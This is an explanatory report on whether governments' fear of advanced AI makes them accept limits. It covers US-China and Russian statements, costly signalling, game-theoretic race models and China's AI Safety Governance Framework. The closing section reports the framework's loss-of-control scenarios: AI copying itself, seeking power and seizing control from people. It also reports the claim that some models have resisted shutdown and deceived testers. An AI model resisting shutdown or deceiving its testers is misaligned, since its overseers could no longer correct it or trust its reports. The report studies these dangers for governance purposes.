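# Does governments' concern about advanced AI make them willing to agree on limits?

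## What counts as official concern about AI, and what counts as a limit?

Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the successors their developers expect to build. Officials in China, Russia, the United States and Europe have all called it dangerous, but their governments also promote it. In November 2023 the American and Chinese governments recognised a need for formal talks on its risks. Their representatives met in Geneva six months later, and Sandia National Laboratories judged the outcomes modest in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold further talks and to open a line for warning each other of AI incidents. Neither the talks nor the line obliges anyone to build less AI or to build it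 more slowly.

Whether governments' concern about AI is leading to limits depends on how both terms are defined. A limit is a commitment not to build, train, deploy or use some kind of AI, or to do so only under set conditions, and it has to bind the government that makes it. *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (The Straits Times, 2026) listed American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China among the disputes before the summit. These restrictions do not qualify as limits, because they slow a rival's AI without restricting American AI. Official concern is harder to define, because officials use "AI risk" to mean at least six different dangers.

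### The dangers that officials name

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Xi touched on it at the September summit when he said that the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). China's cybersecurity standards committee lists "Control Remains with Humans" among nine ethical principles, according to *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026), an English version published by SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards. Vladimir Putin came close to the subject on 1 October 2026 at the Valdai Club, a Russian forum on foreign policy. He said that AI had already made decisions based on its own understanding of what was expedient, in both civilian and military use. He added that algorithms will take on more and more responsibility, according to *Путин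 предупредил об опасности цифрового тоталитаризма* (2026), a report in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. His concern is about handing decisions to machines, which need not mean that people cannot switch them off.

Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, for example to carry out cyberattacks or help make biological weapons. A text from CISS, the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the fear that small groups or individuals could gain capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. It also describes the danger of accidents between rival powers, in which one side may mistake the other's AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. Before the summit, The Straits Times also listed how to prevent such mistakes among the open questions. This danger gives two governments a reason to talk even if each is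 confident that it controls its own systems.

Two further dangers, dependence on foreign technology and a threat to political order, concern the state itself. Putin told an AI conference on 26 November 2026 that Russia must not end up in a position where someone abroad can "press a button and everything stops working", according to the Russian daily Kommersant, *Путин* (2026). In the same speech, he warned that a model trained on foreign values quietly suggests those values to millions of people and shapes their thinking.

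The sixth danger is losing a race to a rival, which can lead to dependence, since a country that falls behind may have to buy from the countries ahead. Officials call this a risk of AI too, but they treat it as a reason against restraint, as Putin did in his November speech. He recalled having said about ten years earlier that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He now thought that owning the most advanced AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority, Anadolu Agency reported in *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı*, but he called reliance on foreign systems a risk to Russia's security and values. He concluded that Russia should develop its own models and build data centres quickly. A count of official warnings about AI would include this one, although it suggests less willingness to hold back.

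Loss of control, misuse by third parties and military accidents can hurt rivals together, so each has some reason to want the other to be careful. When the concern is dependence, political order or the race, one government's loss is often another's gain. Political scientists call advantage measured against a rival "relative gains". A government that worries only about relative gains has no reason to limit itself, but if it is behind, it may have a strong reason to want a limit on the leader.

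### The steps of commitment

The scale below ranks agreements on AI by how much they require of governments, from very little to a great deal.

| Step | What governments undertake | What each gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | To meet and exchange views | Officials' time |
| Incident warnings | To tell each other of serious events involving an AI system | Some secrecy about failures |
| Shared tests | To test systems by common methods or compare results | Some secrecy about what its systems can do |
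| Bans on particular uses | To keep AI out of a named task, such as the decision to launch nuclear weapons | A military or commercial option |
| Caps or pauses | To stop or hold back the development of more capable systems | A possible lead over rivals, and the income it would bring |

Only the last two steps are limits in the strict sense. Shared tests become a limit if a government promises not to release a system that fails them.

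The Geneva talks were on the first step and the September 2026 line is on the second. Specialists also tend to propose measures on the lower steps. *China US launch AI dialogue* quotes a Tsinghua scholar who called a sweeping framework between the two countries "unrealistic" and recommended technical exchanges on safety evaluation, scenario exercises, work on shared terminology and communication about incidents.

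Agreement on a modest step is weak evidence that governments will agree to a more demanding one. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary, communication-only line, "imposing no enforceable commitments and granting no asymmetric advantage". Those features make the line easy to accept, even for governments with quite different beliefs about AI. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has spoken of human control, yet both accepted such a line at the summit.

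Suppose, with invented figures, that a worried government would have a 90% chance of accepting a hotline for warnings and an unworried one an 80% chance. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that the government is worried by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so it is almost no evidence of worry. Now suppose that a worried government would have a 20% chance of accepting a cap on development and an unworried one a 1% chance. Acceptance of the cap multiplies the odds by 20. Refusal multiplies them by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.8, so it is only weak evidence that the government's alarm is false. Most of the worried governments in this example also refuse the cap, perhaps because they cannot check whether a rival complies.

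Small steps may still lead to larger ones. The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts told CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), that its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. A writer for China-US Focus was less hopeful, calling an incident hotline "of questionable value" given earlier trouble with crisis lines between the two countries. A government can also stop at small steps because no one in it is responsible for going further. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some part in governing advanced AI, none of which is clearly in charge of testing models or of diplomacy, and finds a similar problem in China.

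### How to infer what officials believe

Nobody can observe officials' beliefs directly, and officials often have reasons to overstate or hide them. International relations scholars therefore look for costly signals, which are statements or acts that a government would be unlikely to make unless it meant them, because of what it could lose. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). Leaders tie their hands when they create a penalty that they will suffer later if they fail to follow through, typically imposed by their own public. They sink costs when they spend resources at the outset, for instance by mobilising troops.

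Suppose a government can signal concern about an issue by accepting a sunk cost, *c*. Being believed is worth *H* to a government that cares and a smaller amount, *L*, to one that is pretending. If *c* lies between *L* and *H*, only the government that cares will send the signal. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* gives the general rule that less resolved actors care less about the issue and will not bear the cost. If *c* is below *L*, both will send the signal and it carries no information. With tied hands, a government incurs a penalty only if it breaks its promise. A sincere government expects to keep its promise and avoid the penalty, while an insincere one expects to incur it and will stay silent if the penalty exceeds what it hopes to gain.

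In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war at the outset. Fearon conceded that it is a puzzle why the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in every real case.

Applying this argument about military crises to AI takes some care. In a crisis, the public punishes a leader who threatens and then backs down. A promise of restraint ties a leader's hands only if someone would punish him for racing ahead, and it is far from obvious that voters would, especially if they believed the rival was cheating. Slantchev notes that scholars often say democratic leaders signal their preferences better because their politics are openly contested. If so, a pledge by Xi or Putin would be weaker evidence than the same pledge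 from an elected leader. But foreign audiences can punish leaders too. Slantchev himself argues that military actions sink costs and tie hands at once, and much regulation probably does the same. A licensing law, for example, costs companies money from the first day and embarrasses a government that repeals it.

Researchers at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, have applied the scheme to AI. They count policy statements, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test models as ways of tying hands, and licensing rules and testing facilities as sunk costs. They also add two kinds of cost. A government continues to bear instalment costs in the future, for example through sustained verification or accounting for the chips in data centres. It bears reducible costs at once but may partly recover them, for example through research on more interpretable models. The researchers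 warn that rivals misread signals, and that private companies, which build most AI systems, may send signals of their own.

Evidence about official belief can be ranked by how much effort or commitment it requires of officials, with speeches lowest. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #19*, one of China's seven highest officials warned at Davos in 2025 against unrestrained AI competition, but the warning didn't oblige him to do anything. Policy documents are somewhat stronger evidence, because several agencies usually have to agree on them and subordinates act on them. When Chinese officials revised their national framework on AI safety, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory told readers of China Daily that its core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, which he called a "major leap".

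Votes and signatures are hard to interpret. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, points out that scholars long confused an institution's ability to commit a state to future conduct with its ability to reveal what the state already wanted. A vote for a non-binding text does little to commit a state, and it may also reveal little about what the state wants if the government expects the text to have no effect on its own laboratories.

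The rules a government imposes on its own companies show which dangers it will burden them to prevent. China's national standard for generative AI services, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and which CSET translated as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), requires providers to reject a source of training data if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". At least 90 percent of a model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks. The list begins with incitement to subvert state power and goes on to include discrimination, commercial violations and injury to other people's rights, but it does not name loss of human control or help in building weapons. *AI Safety in China #21* likewise observed that the country's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms and left emerging frontier risks aside. The standard is therefore good evidence of concern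 about political order, which gives China no particular reason to agree on anything with the United States. Even this evidence is limited, because CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) found it unclear how far Chinese companies, in a hurry to release new models, will follow such rules.

The strongest evidence would be a constraint that a government accepts even though it weakens its own position, such as letting a rival's inspectors count its chips. Voluntary measures are much weaker evidence. For example, the American executive order of June 2026 began a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but companies are free to decline.

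### Cheap talk, audiences and translation

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without giving anything up. Putin gave a clear example on 1 October, when he said that the world must work out rules for AI in good time but named no rule that Russia would accept (state broadcaster RT, *Путин*, 2026). The American and Chinese descriptions of the Geneva talks were no more informative. Geopolitechs, in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, quotes the Americans calling the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese calling them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Cheap talk can be sincere, but an observer cannot tell from the words alone whether it is.

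Officials also adapt what they say to their audience. At Valdai, before a foreign-policy audience, Putin warned of a "digital totalitarianism" as grim as the totalitarian societies of the past, though he granted that nobody can stop technical progress. Eight weeks later, at the AI conference, he promised that Russia would strive to spread AI to all areas of the economy and of people's lives, according to the state agency Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). The two positions are compatible, but either speech alone would give a very different impression of his priorities.

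Even careful readers can differ over Chinese statements on AI because the word *ānquán* covers both "safety", which in English suggests preventing accidents, and "security", which suggests guarding against attack or sabotage. The Chinese standard's own English title uses "security", while CSET's translation uses "safety". In December 2024 leading Chinese AI companies issued a pledge on *ānquán* in Chinese and English, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace took it as evidence of a "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking on catastrophic risks. Alex Colville disagreed in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), where he found that ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the national standards, which put political security first.

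Colville's evidence is strong on the order of priorities, but it does not show that worry about catastrophe is absent. Chinese plans for technical standards have referred explicitly to frontier risks. Reading the list of dangers that follows the word is safer than relying on the word itself.

An American phrase can mislead in the same way. The White House said the September summit set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both names. American officials said both leaders had agreed on the new term, but the notice from China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses only "artificial intelligence". Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and on 29 September he signed an order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with his own term, according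 to a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). Elsewhere "superintelligence" means AI far beyond human ability, so readers could wrongly think the two presidents had agreed to discuss machines of that kind.

### Four explanations to test

Suppose that a government voices real alarm and also accepts some form of coordination. There are at least four ways to connect the two.

The most natural explanation is that concern causes coordination, because officials who come to believe in a danger accept constraints they would otherwise refuse. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, relied partly on this reasoning in September 2026 when it argued that recent "rogue AI incidents" made it urgent for the two governments to discuss loss of control despite their distrust. If the explanation is right, a frightening event should move governments up the steps even when nobody's position in the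 race has changed.

Alternatively, officials may voice concern because coordination would benefit them. A government that trails would gain from a pause by the leader, and citing a shared danger is a respectable way to ask for one. If so, it should warn less as it catches up, and its proposals should restrict its rival more than itself. A small piece of evidence against this explanation in China's case is that, according to a CISS commentary, China has not publicly set out specific objectives for the renewed dialogue. A government using alarm as a bargaining tool would presumably know what it wanted in return.

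A third possibility is that officials are sincere, but both their concern and their willingness to accept limits depend on their state's position in the AI race. Leaders of states that are ahead hear mostly from companies that want to keep going, while leaders of states that are behind notice the hazards more easily and have less to lose by stopping. In public, this sincere concern looks almost identical to alarm voiced for strategic advantage. Domestic spending may help distinguish the two, since officials who believe their own warnings should fund protection against the danger even when other countries aren't watching.

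Finally, concern may have no effect unless the rival shares it and each side can check that the other complies. If so, sincere alarm without those conditions would lead to hotlines and dialogues, where cheating gains little, but talks on caps and pauses would stall. The record of the two great powers up to September 2026 fits that pattern, but it would also fit if neither government were much alarmed. Cases where a government's fear changed and its position did not, or the reverse, are therefore better evidence than more speeches.

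## Does fear of a shared danger make rivals more likely to hold back?

A government that fears a shared danger will hold back if the danger looks large enough compared with what it could gain by racing. But across a wide range of levels of fear, it will hold back only if it expects its rival to do the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show where that range begins and ends.

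### A model with two states

Two states choose at the same time whether to race towards more capable AI or to hold back. A state that races alone gains an advantage worth *g*, and its rival loses *g*. If both race, neither gets ahead. Racing can also cause a catastrophe, such as a loss of control, in which each state would lose *D*. The probability of catastrophe is *p* if one state races, *q* if both do, and zero if neither does. One state's expected payoffs are as follows.

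| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −*g* − *pD* |
| State races | *g* − *pD* | −*qD* |

If its rival holds back, a state does better by racing when *g* exceeds *pD*. If its rival races, the state does better by racing too when −*qD* is greater than −*g* − *pD*, that is, when *g* exceeds (*q* − *p*)*D*. Only the difference between *q* and *p* matters in this second case, because the rival's racing endangers the state whether or not the state races.

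Let *g* be 10 and *D* be 1,000. These figures are invented, as are the next table's three sets of beliefs about the probabilities.

| Beliefs | Both hold back | State races alone | State holds back alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5%, *q* = 0.8% | 0 | 5 | −15 | −8 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| *p* = 2%, *q* = 2.5% | 0 | −10 | −30 | −25 | Do what the rival does |
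| *p* = 3%, *q* = 5% | 0 | −20 | −40 | −50 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

Two states with the mildest fears are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, each gets −8 instead of the 0 it would get if both held back. States with the strongest fears hold back even without a treaty.

The middle row is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will, and to race otherwise. If a state with these beliefs puts the chance that its rival will hold back at *r*, its average payoff is −30(1 − *r*) from holding back and −10*r* − 25(1 − *r*) from racing. Holding back is better when *r* is greater than one third.

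Some heads of AI companies have described such preferences. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

States can become much more alarmed without changing what they do. With the probabilities in the top row, *D* would have to more than double before a state preferred holding back alongside a restrained rival to racing ahead of it. A larger prize makes racing more attractive. In the middle row, if *g* rises from 10 to more than 20, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, even though both states are as frightened as before.

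### One worried state and one unworried state

Suppose a worried state (the middle row) faces an unworried one (the top row). The unworried state races whatever the other does. If the worried state understands this, it races too, because it expects −25 from racing and −30 from holding back alone. It considers this a very bad outcome and would gladly have accepted a mutual limit. Since both governments race, an observer could not tell from their conduct which one was worried.

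The states can't easily solve this problem by talking. The unworried state gets 5 if its rival holds back and −8 if its rival races, so it has a strong incentive to claim to be worried. The worried state knows this, and should discount the claim unless its rival backs it with an action that an unworried state would be unwilling to take.

Greater alarm on one side alone doesn't produce a mutual limit either. If the worried state's estimate of *D* rose above 2,000, it would hold back whatever its rival did, and the unworried state would race alone. Both will hold back only if the unworried state becomes more worried or expects less from winning, and the worried state learns of the change.

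### Trust and the fear of being exploited

The political scientist Robert Jervis used the assurance game to explain why states that all want peace may still arm. He called it the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story in which hunters who trap a stag together eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) added a difficulty that the hunters don't have, the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe.

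Jervis listed several changes that would make cooperation more likely: greater gains from mutual restraint, greater harm from mutual hostility, smaller gains from exploiting the other side, smaller losses from being exploited, and a stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate. Fear of a shared catastrophe mainly raises the expected harm from mutual hostility, so it is only one influence among several. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drove the security dilemma most strongly.

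The two-state model gives him some support. So far, a state that holds back alone has lost exactly what its rival gains. Suppose it could cut that loss from 10 to 4, perhaps by keeping the means to catch up quickly. With the beliefs in the middle row, if its rival raced, it would then get −24 by holding back and −25 by racing. It would hold back whether or not its rival did, even though its fear of catastrophe had not changed.

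Jervis also thought that inspection could help when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to, as in the middle row of the table. In the top row, inspectors would only confirm that both sides were racing. He also recommended breaking a large bargain into small ones, so that each side can check the other's conduct before it risks much. This is an argument for starting with incident warnings and shared tests.

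Officials may also fail to notice that mutual restraint is possible. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about rival railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer favoured building after comparing what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both did. He did not mention that neither might build.

### Rivalry and relative gains

In the model, each state cares only about its own payoff. A state concerned with relative gains also counts its rival's losses as a benefit. With the beliefs in the middle row, a state that races alone loses 10 and its rival loses 30. If the state gives its rival's losses more than a third of the weight it gives its own, it prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A state that cared only about the difference between the two payoffs would race no matter how large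 *D* was, because a catastrophe that harms both sides equally doesn't change that difference.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a similar idea into an early formal model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. Each team values its own successful AI at 1, a rival's at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

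Less enmity always means less risk in this model. When two teams know each other's capabilities and *µ* is 2, the risk of disaster is 42% at an enmity of 1 and 23% at an enmity of 0.5. More teams usually mean more risk. If no team knows any capabilities, even its own, and enmity is 1, the risk rises from zero with two teams to 60% with five.

These results show how rivalry reduces caution, but not what growing fear would do. Teams in the model can be careful but cannot decline to race, and they never consider a disaster worse than a bitter enemy's victory.

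### How much danger a second racer adds

More recent models let the harm from a disaster vary, and they differ on whether greater harm would stop a race. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about the gap between *p* and *q*. If the dangers from two racers add up, so that *q* is twice *p*, racing is worthwhile whenever *g* exceeds *pD*, whether or not the rival races, so there is no assurance game between always racing and always holding back. If a second racer adds no danger, so that *q* equals *p*, racing against a racing rival is worthwhile for any positive *g*, however terrible the catastrophe.

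*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) draws the same contrast for AI that builds better AI. At a risk setting of 3/2, pressing ahead is bad even for the player who does it if the risks add up, but the players are in a stag hunt if they do not. The paper suggests that the right model is probably somewhere in between.

A second racer could also more than double the danger, for instance if haste on both sides made accidents between them likely. With *p* at 0.5% and *q* at 3%, a state does best by racing if its rival holds back and by holding back if its rival races. Game theorists call this situation Chicken. As Jervis explains, each side then tries to convince the other that it will stand firm, so a government has a reason to hide its fear.

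*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thought in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less weight to reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. The study assumes that if either country accelerates, both lose *c*, and that the loss is no larger if both accelerate. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of arriving first.

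The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) exceeds *c*, and otherwise in a coordination game like the assurance game. For example, with *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.25, mutual restraint is stable only if *c* exceeds 20. Mutual acceleration remains stable however high *c* is, so in this model fear can make cooperation possible but cannot guarantee it. In a version with repeated decisions, cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. Threats to punish cheating work only if countries can detect it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, likewise finds that cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation.

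Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much gloomier. He models a player deciding whether to deploy AGI before its rival does. The one who deploys pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the system is safe, which happens with probability *π*. If it is unsafe, both lose *D*. Both face the same expected loss whoever deploys, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. If the winner takes everything, deploying first is better once *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, however large *D* is.

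With *I* at 10, *π* at 90% and *D* at 1,000, a player would deploy for any prize above about 11, but would lose on average unless the prize exceeded about 122. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region" and shows that it widens as *D* grows, because the break-even prize rises while the prize needed to make a player deploy stays the same. He concludes that even smaller disasters would not slow the race.

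This conclusion depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy. If a player can expect its rival to wait when it waits, it should compare deploying with a world in which nobody deploys, and *D* matters again. Tan acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues study players who can still choose whether to start a race, while he studies players already in one. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) supports the more hopeful view, arguing that a race to superintelligence is dangerous enough to be a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game.

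Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a pause on superintelligence to serve a state's own interests. They assume that a state which wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and they measure the harm from a catastrophe against the value of winning safely. Under their formulas, for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, a mutual pause is stable once the harm exceeds about 1.6 times that value. A state would pause while its rival raced only if the harm exceeded about 8.9 times that value. If the uncertainty doubles, the two thresholds fall to roughly 0.8 and 2.2.

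Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are raising their estimates of the harm AI could do. They cite expert letters, polls and the creation of AI safety institutes from 2023 onwards. This evidence is weaker than their mathematics, because a government can found an institute without giving up anything in a race. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

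### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that rivals are less safe when they know more about each other, because teams that discover they are almost level cut their precautions to get ahead. In their model, with two teams, an enmity of 1 and *µ* at 2, the risk of disaster is zero when nobody knows any team's capabilities, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when everyone knows everything.

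Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, showed that this result depends on how reliably the better performer wins. In their model of two states, luck can let the weaker one win, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead matters. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is high, as Armstrong and colleagues found at high enmity. It is safer when decisiveness is low, because cutting corners then gains little even for states that are almost level. In the case they plot, public knowledge goes from safer to more dangerous at a decisiveness of 6. They also found the race becomes more dangerous if the eventual loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, since each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

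These models deal with information about who is ahead. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask what happens when a player can see whether its rival has stopped. The players are two firms, and stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh say the model may also apply to the United States and China. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a predictable point. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster.

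Trust also matters, because either firm may suspect that its rival is the type that never stops. Two rational firms race to disaster when trust is low, but almost never when it is high. At levels in between, either outcome is possible, and somewhat faster detection can do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and both are possible in between. These three cases closely parallel the three rows of the two-state model, even though the firms here decide continuously. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time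 before deploying them.

The best arrangement would therefore probably let each side see that the other had stopped without showing exactly how close the race was. That may be hard, since an inspector who counts chips or training runs to confirm that a side has stopped is likely to learn how close the race was too.

### What changes if the assumptions are wrong

Governments also respond to domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues concede that an American administration competes for votes every four years, which may lead it to prefer short-term gains to the country's long-term interests. Suppose leaders with the beliefs in the middle row expect any catastrophe to come after they leave office, and so count only 40% of the harm. For them *D* is 400 and *pD* is 8, which is less than *g*, so they race whatever the rival does. Fear among the public or scientists may then have no effect on policy.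 Domestic politics can also favour restraint. Jervis observed that a state with pressing needs at home gives up more when it spends on arms, and is less tempted to exploit others.

The model also assumes that a state's beliefs about the danger do not depend on its interests. If those beliefs depend on its position in the race, a country that catches up may move from the middle row to the top row without learning anything new about the danger. The models of Abraham and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues cannot test this, because both assume the two states see the danger the same way.

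The danger may also depend on who leads. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, only the most advanced AI creates the risk, so until a state that is well behind catches up, its racing adds almost no danger. If its racing adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the expected loss is 1 and the gain is 10, so it races even if it fears catastrophe as much as the leader does. The leader therefore has to hold back first. In the restrained equilibrium of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader pauses at a chosen distance past the safe level while the follower keeps racing to catch up.

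A rival's hostility affects whether a lagging state takes risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of risky technology races between states, finds that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. By contrast, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds that falling behind led players in a game to choose unsafe development, even though it could leave both worse off. Unsafe development always scored higher within a round, but it exposed players to a growing risk of losing what they had earned. Once that risk exceeded about 13%, two players who were always unsafe would do worse overall than two who were always safe.

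Finally, a government may believe that racing lowers the danger because it would build the technology more safely than its rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the case for racing usually assumes that someone else is racing or soon will be. Suppose a rival racing alone creates a 2% chance of catastrophe, but the chance falls to 1.5% if a safer state joins and probably wins. Joining then reduces the expected loss by 5, so it is worthwhile even if winning brings no other advantage, and the benefit grows with *D*. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium" and finds similar reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI.

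Fear speeds up the race in this case only because the state expects its rival to race anyway. If the rival held back, racing would create a danger that did not exist before, and the state might well prefer to stop. A government's belief that it is the safer developer is most harmful when its rival believes the same of itself. They cannot both be right, but each will see more reason to race the worse it expects the catastrophe to be.

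## What do Chinese officials say the dangers are, and what has China done about them?

Since 2023 Chinese officials have said that AI must remain under human control, and since 2024 a government standards body has described in growing detail how people might lose that control. But the rules China enforces mostly concern the content AI systems produce for the public. None limits how capable a model may become, and the government is pressing every part of the economy to adopt AI.

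### Official statements from 2023 to 2026

Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas investment programme, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The full text, the ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), calls on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and proposes testing systems according to their level of risk. It urges major countries to be prudent with military AI and calls for joint action against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The second phrase is China's usual term for American export controls, which Washington had tightened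 on AI chips the day before Xi spoke.

In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee promised oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. The promise is a single clause in the decision of the committee's Third Plenum, which set out reforms for the following five years. The same passage also covers food, medicines, biosafety and cybersecurity. Inside China the clause carries more weight than the Initiative, because ministries have to act on plenum decisions. The committee did not specify which dangers the oversight should cover.

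On 25 April 2025, Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the party's top two dozen officials, that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also stressed self-reliance, telling officials to concentrate on mastering advanced chips and basic software.

Three months later, Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that technology should stay under human control however it evolved, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. At the conference, China proposed an international organisation for AI and published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan includes testing for risks and sharing information about threats, along with many measures to spread the technology.

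Xi himself addressed the same conference in July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and said that AI must always be under human control. In the next sentence he called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, another reference to American restrictions.

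Part of this speech probably sounded more precise to Chinese officials than it does in English. Xi asked his audience to take "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. Those are technical categories in the government's AI Safety Governance Framework, and "secondary" risks include AI escaping human control. Two months later, the framework's third version repeated Xi's list of remedies almost word for word and promised answers to four questions he had posed. The concern has therefore spread beyond a technical committee, although Xi gave nothing up by voicing it.

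### Loss of control in the three frameworks

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the fullest official account of how China's specialists see the dangers. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) has published a version each September since 2024. TC260 drafts standards under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator.

| Version | What could happen | Responses proposed |
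|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | AI obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to seize control from people | Emergency controls on AI in key sectors |
| 2.0 (2025) | The same, after a sudden and unexpected leap in intelligence | Human control at critical stages, with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations |
| 3.0 (2026) | AI that improves itself develops faster than people can foresee or control; some models have already resisted shutdown and deceived testers | A framework for managing the risks of AI agents, and study of common principles on catastrophic risks |

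TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks. Uncontrollable AI comes last, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. The table of technical countermeasures at the end has only one for uncontrollable AI, which is that systems used in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas should have efficient emergency controls. Such controls are reasonable for a power grid but would do little about a system that had copied itself elsewhere.

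TC260's official English sounds more definite than its Chinese. It wrote in English that "there is a risk" of AI trying to seize control, but in Chinese that this could not be ruled out. The Straits Times reported the Chinese wording in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

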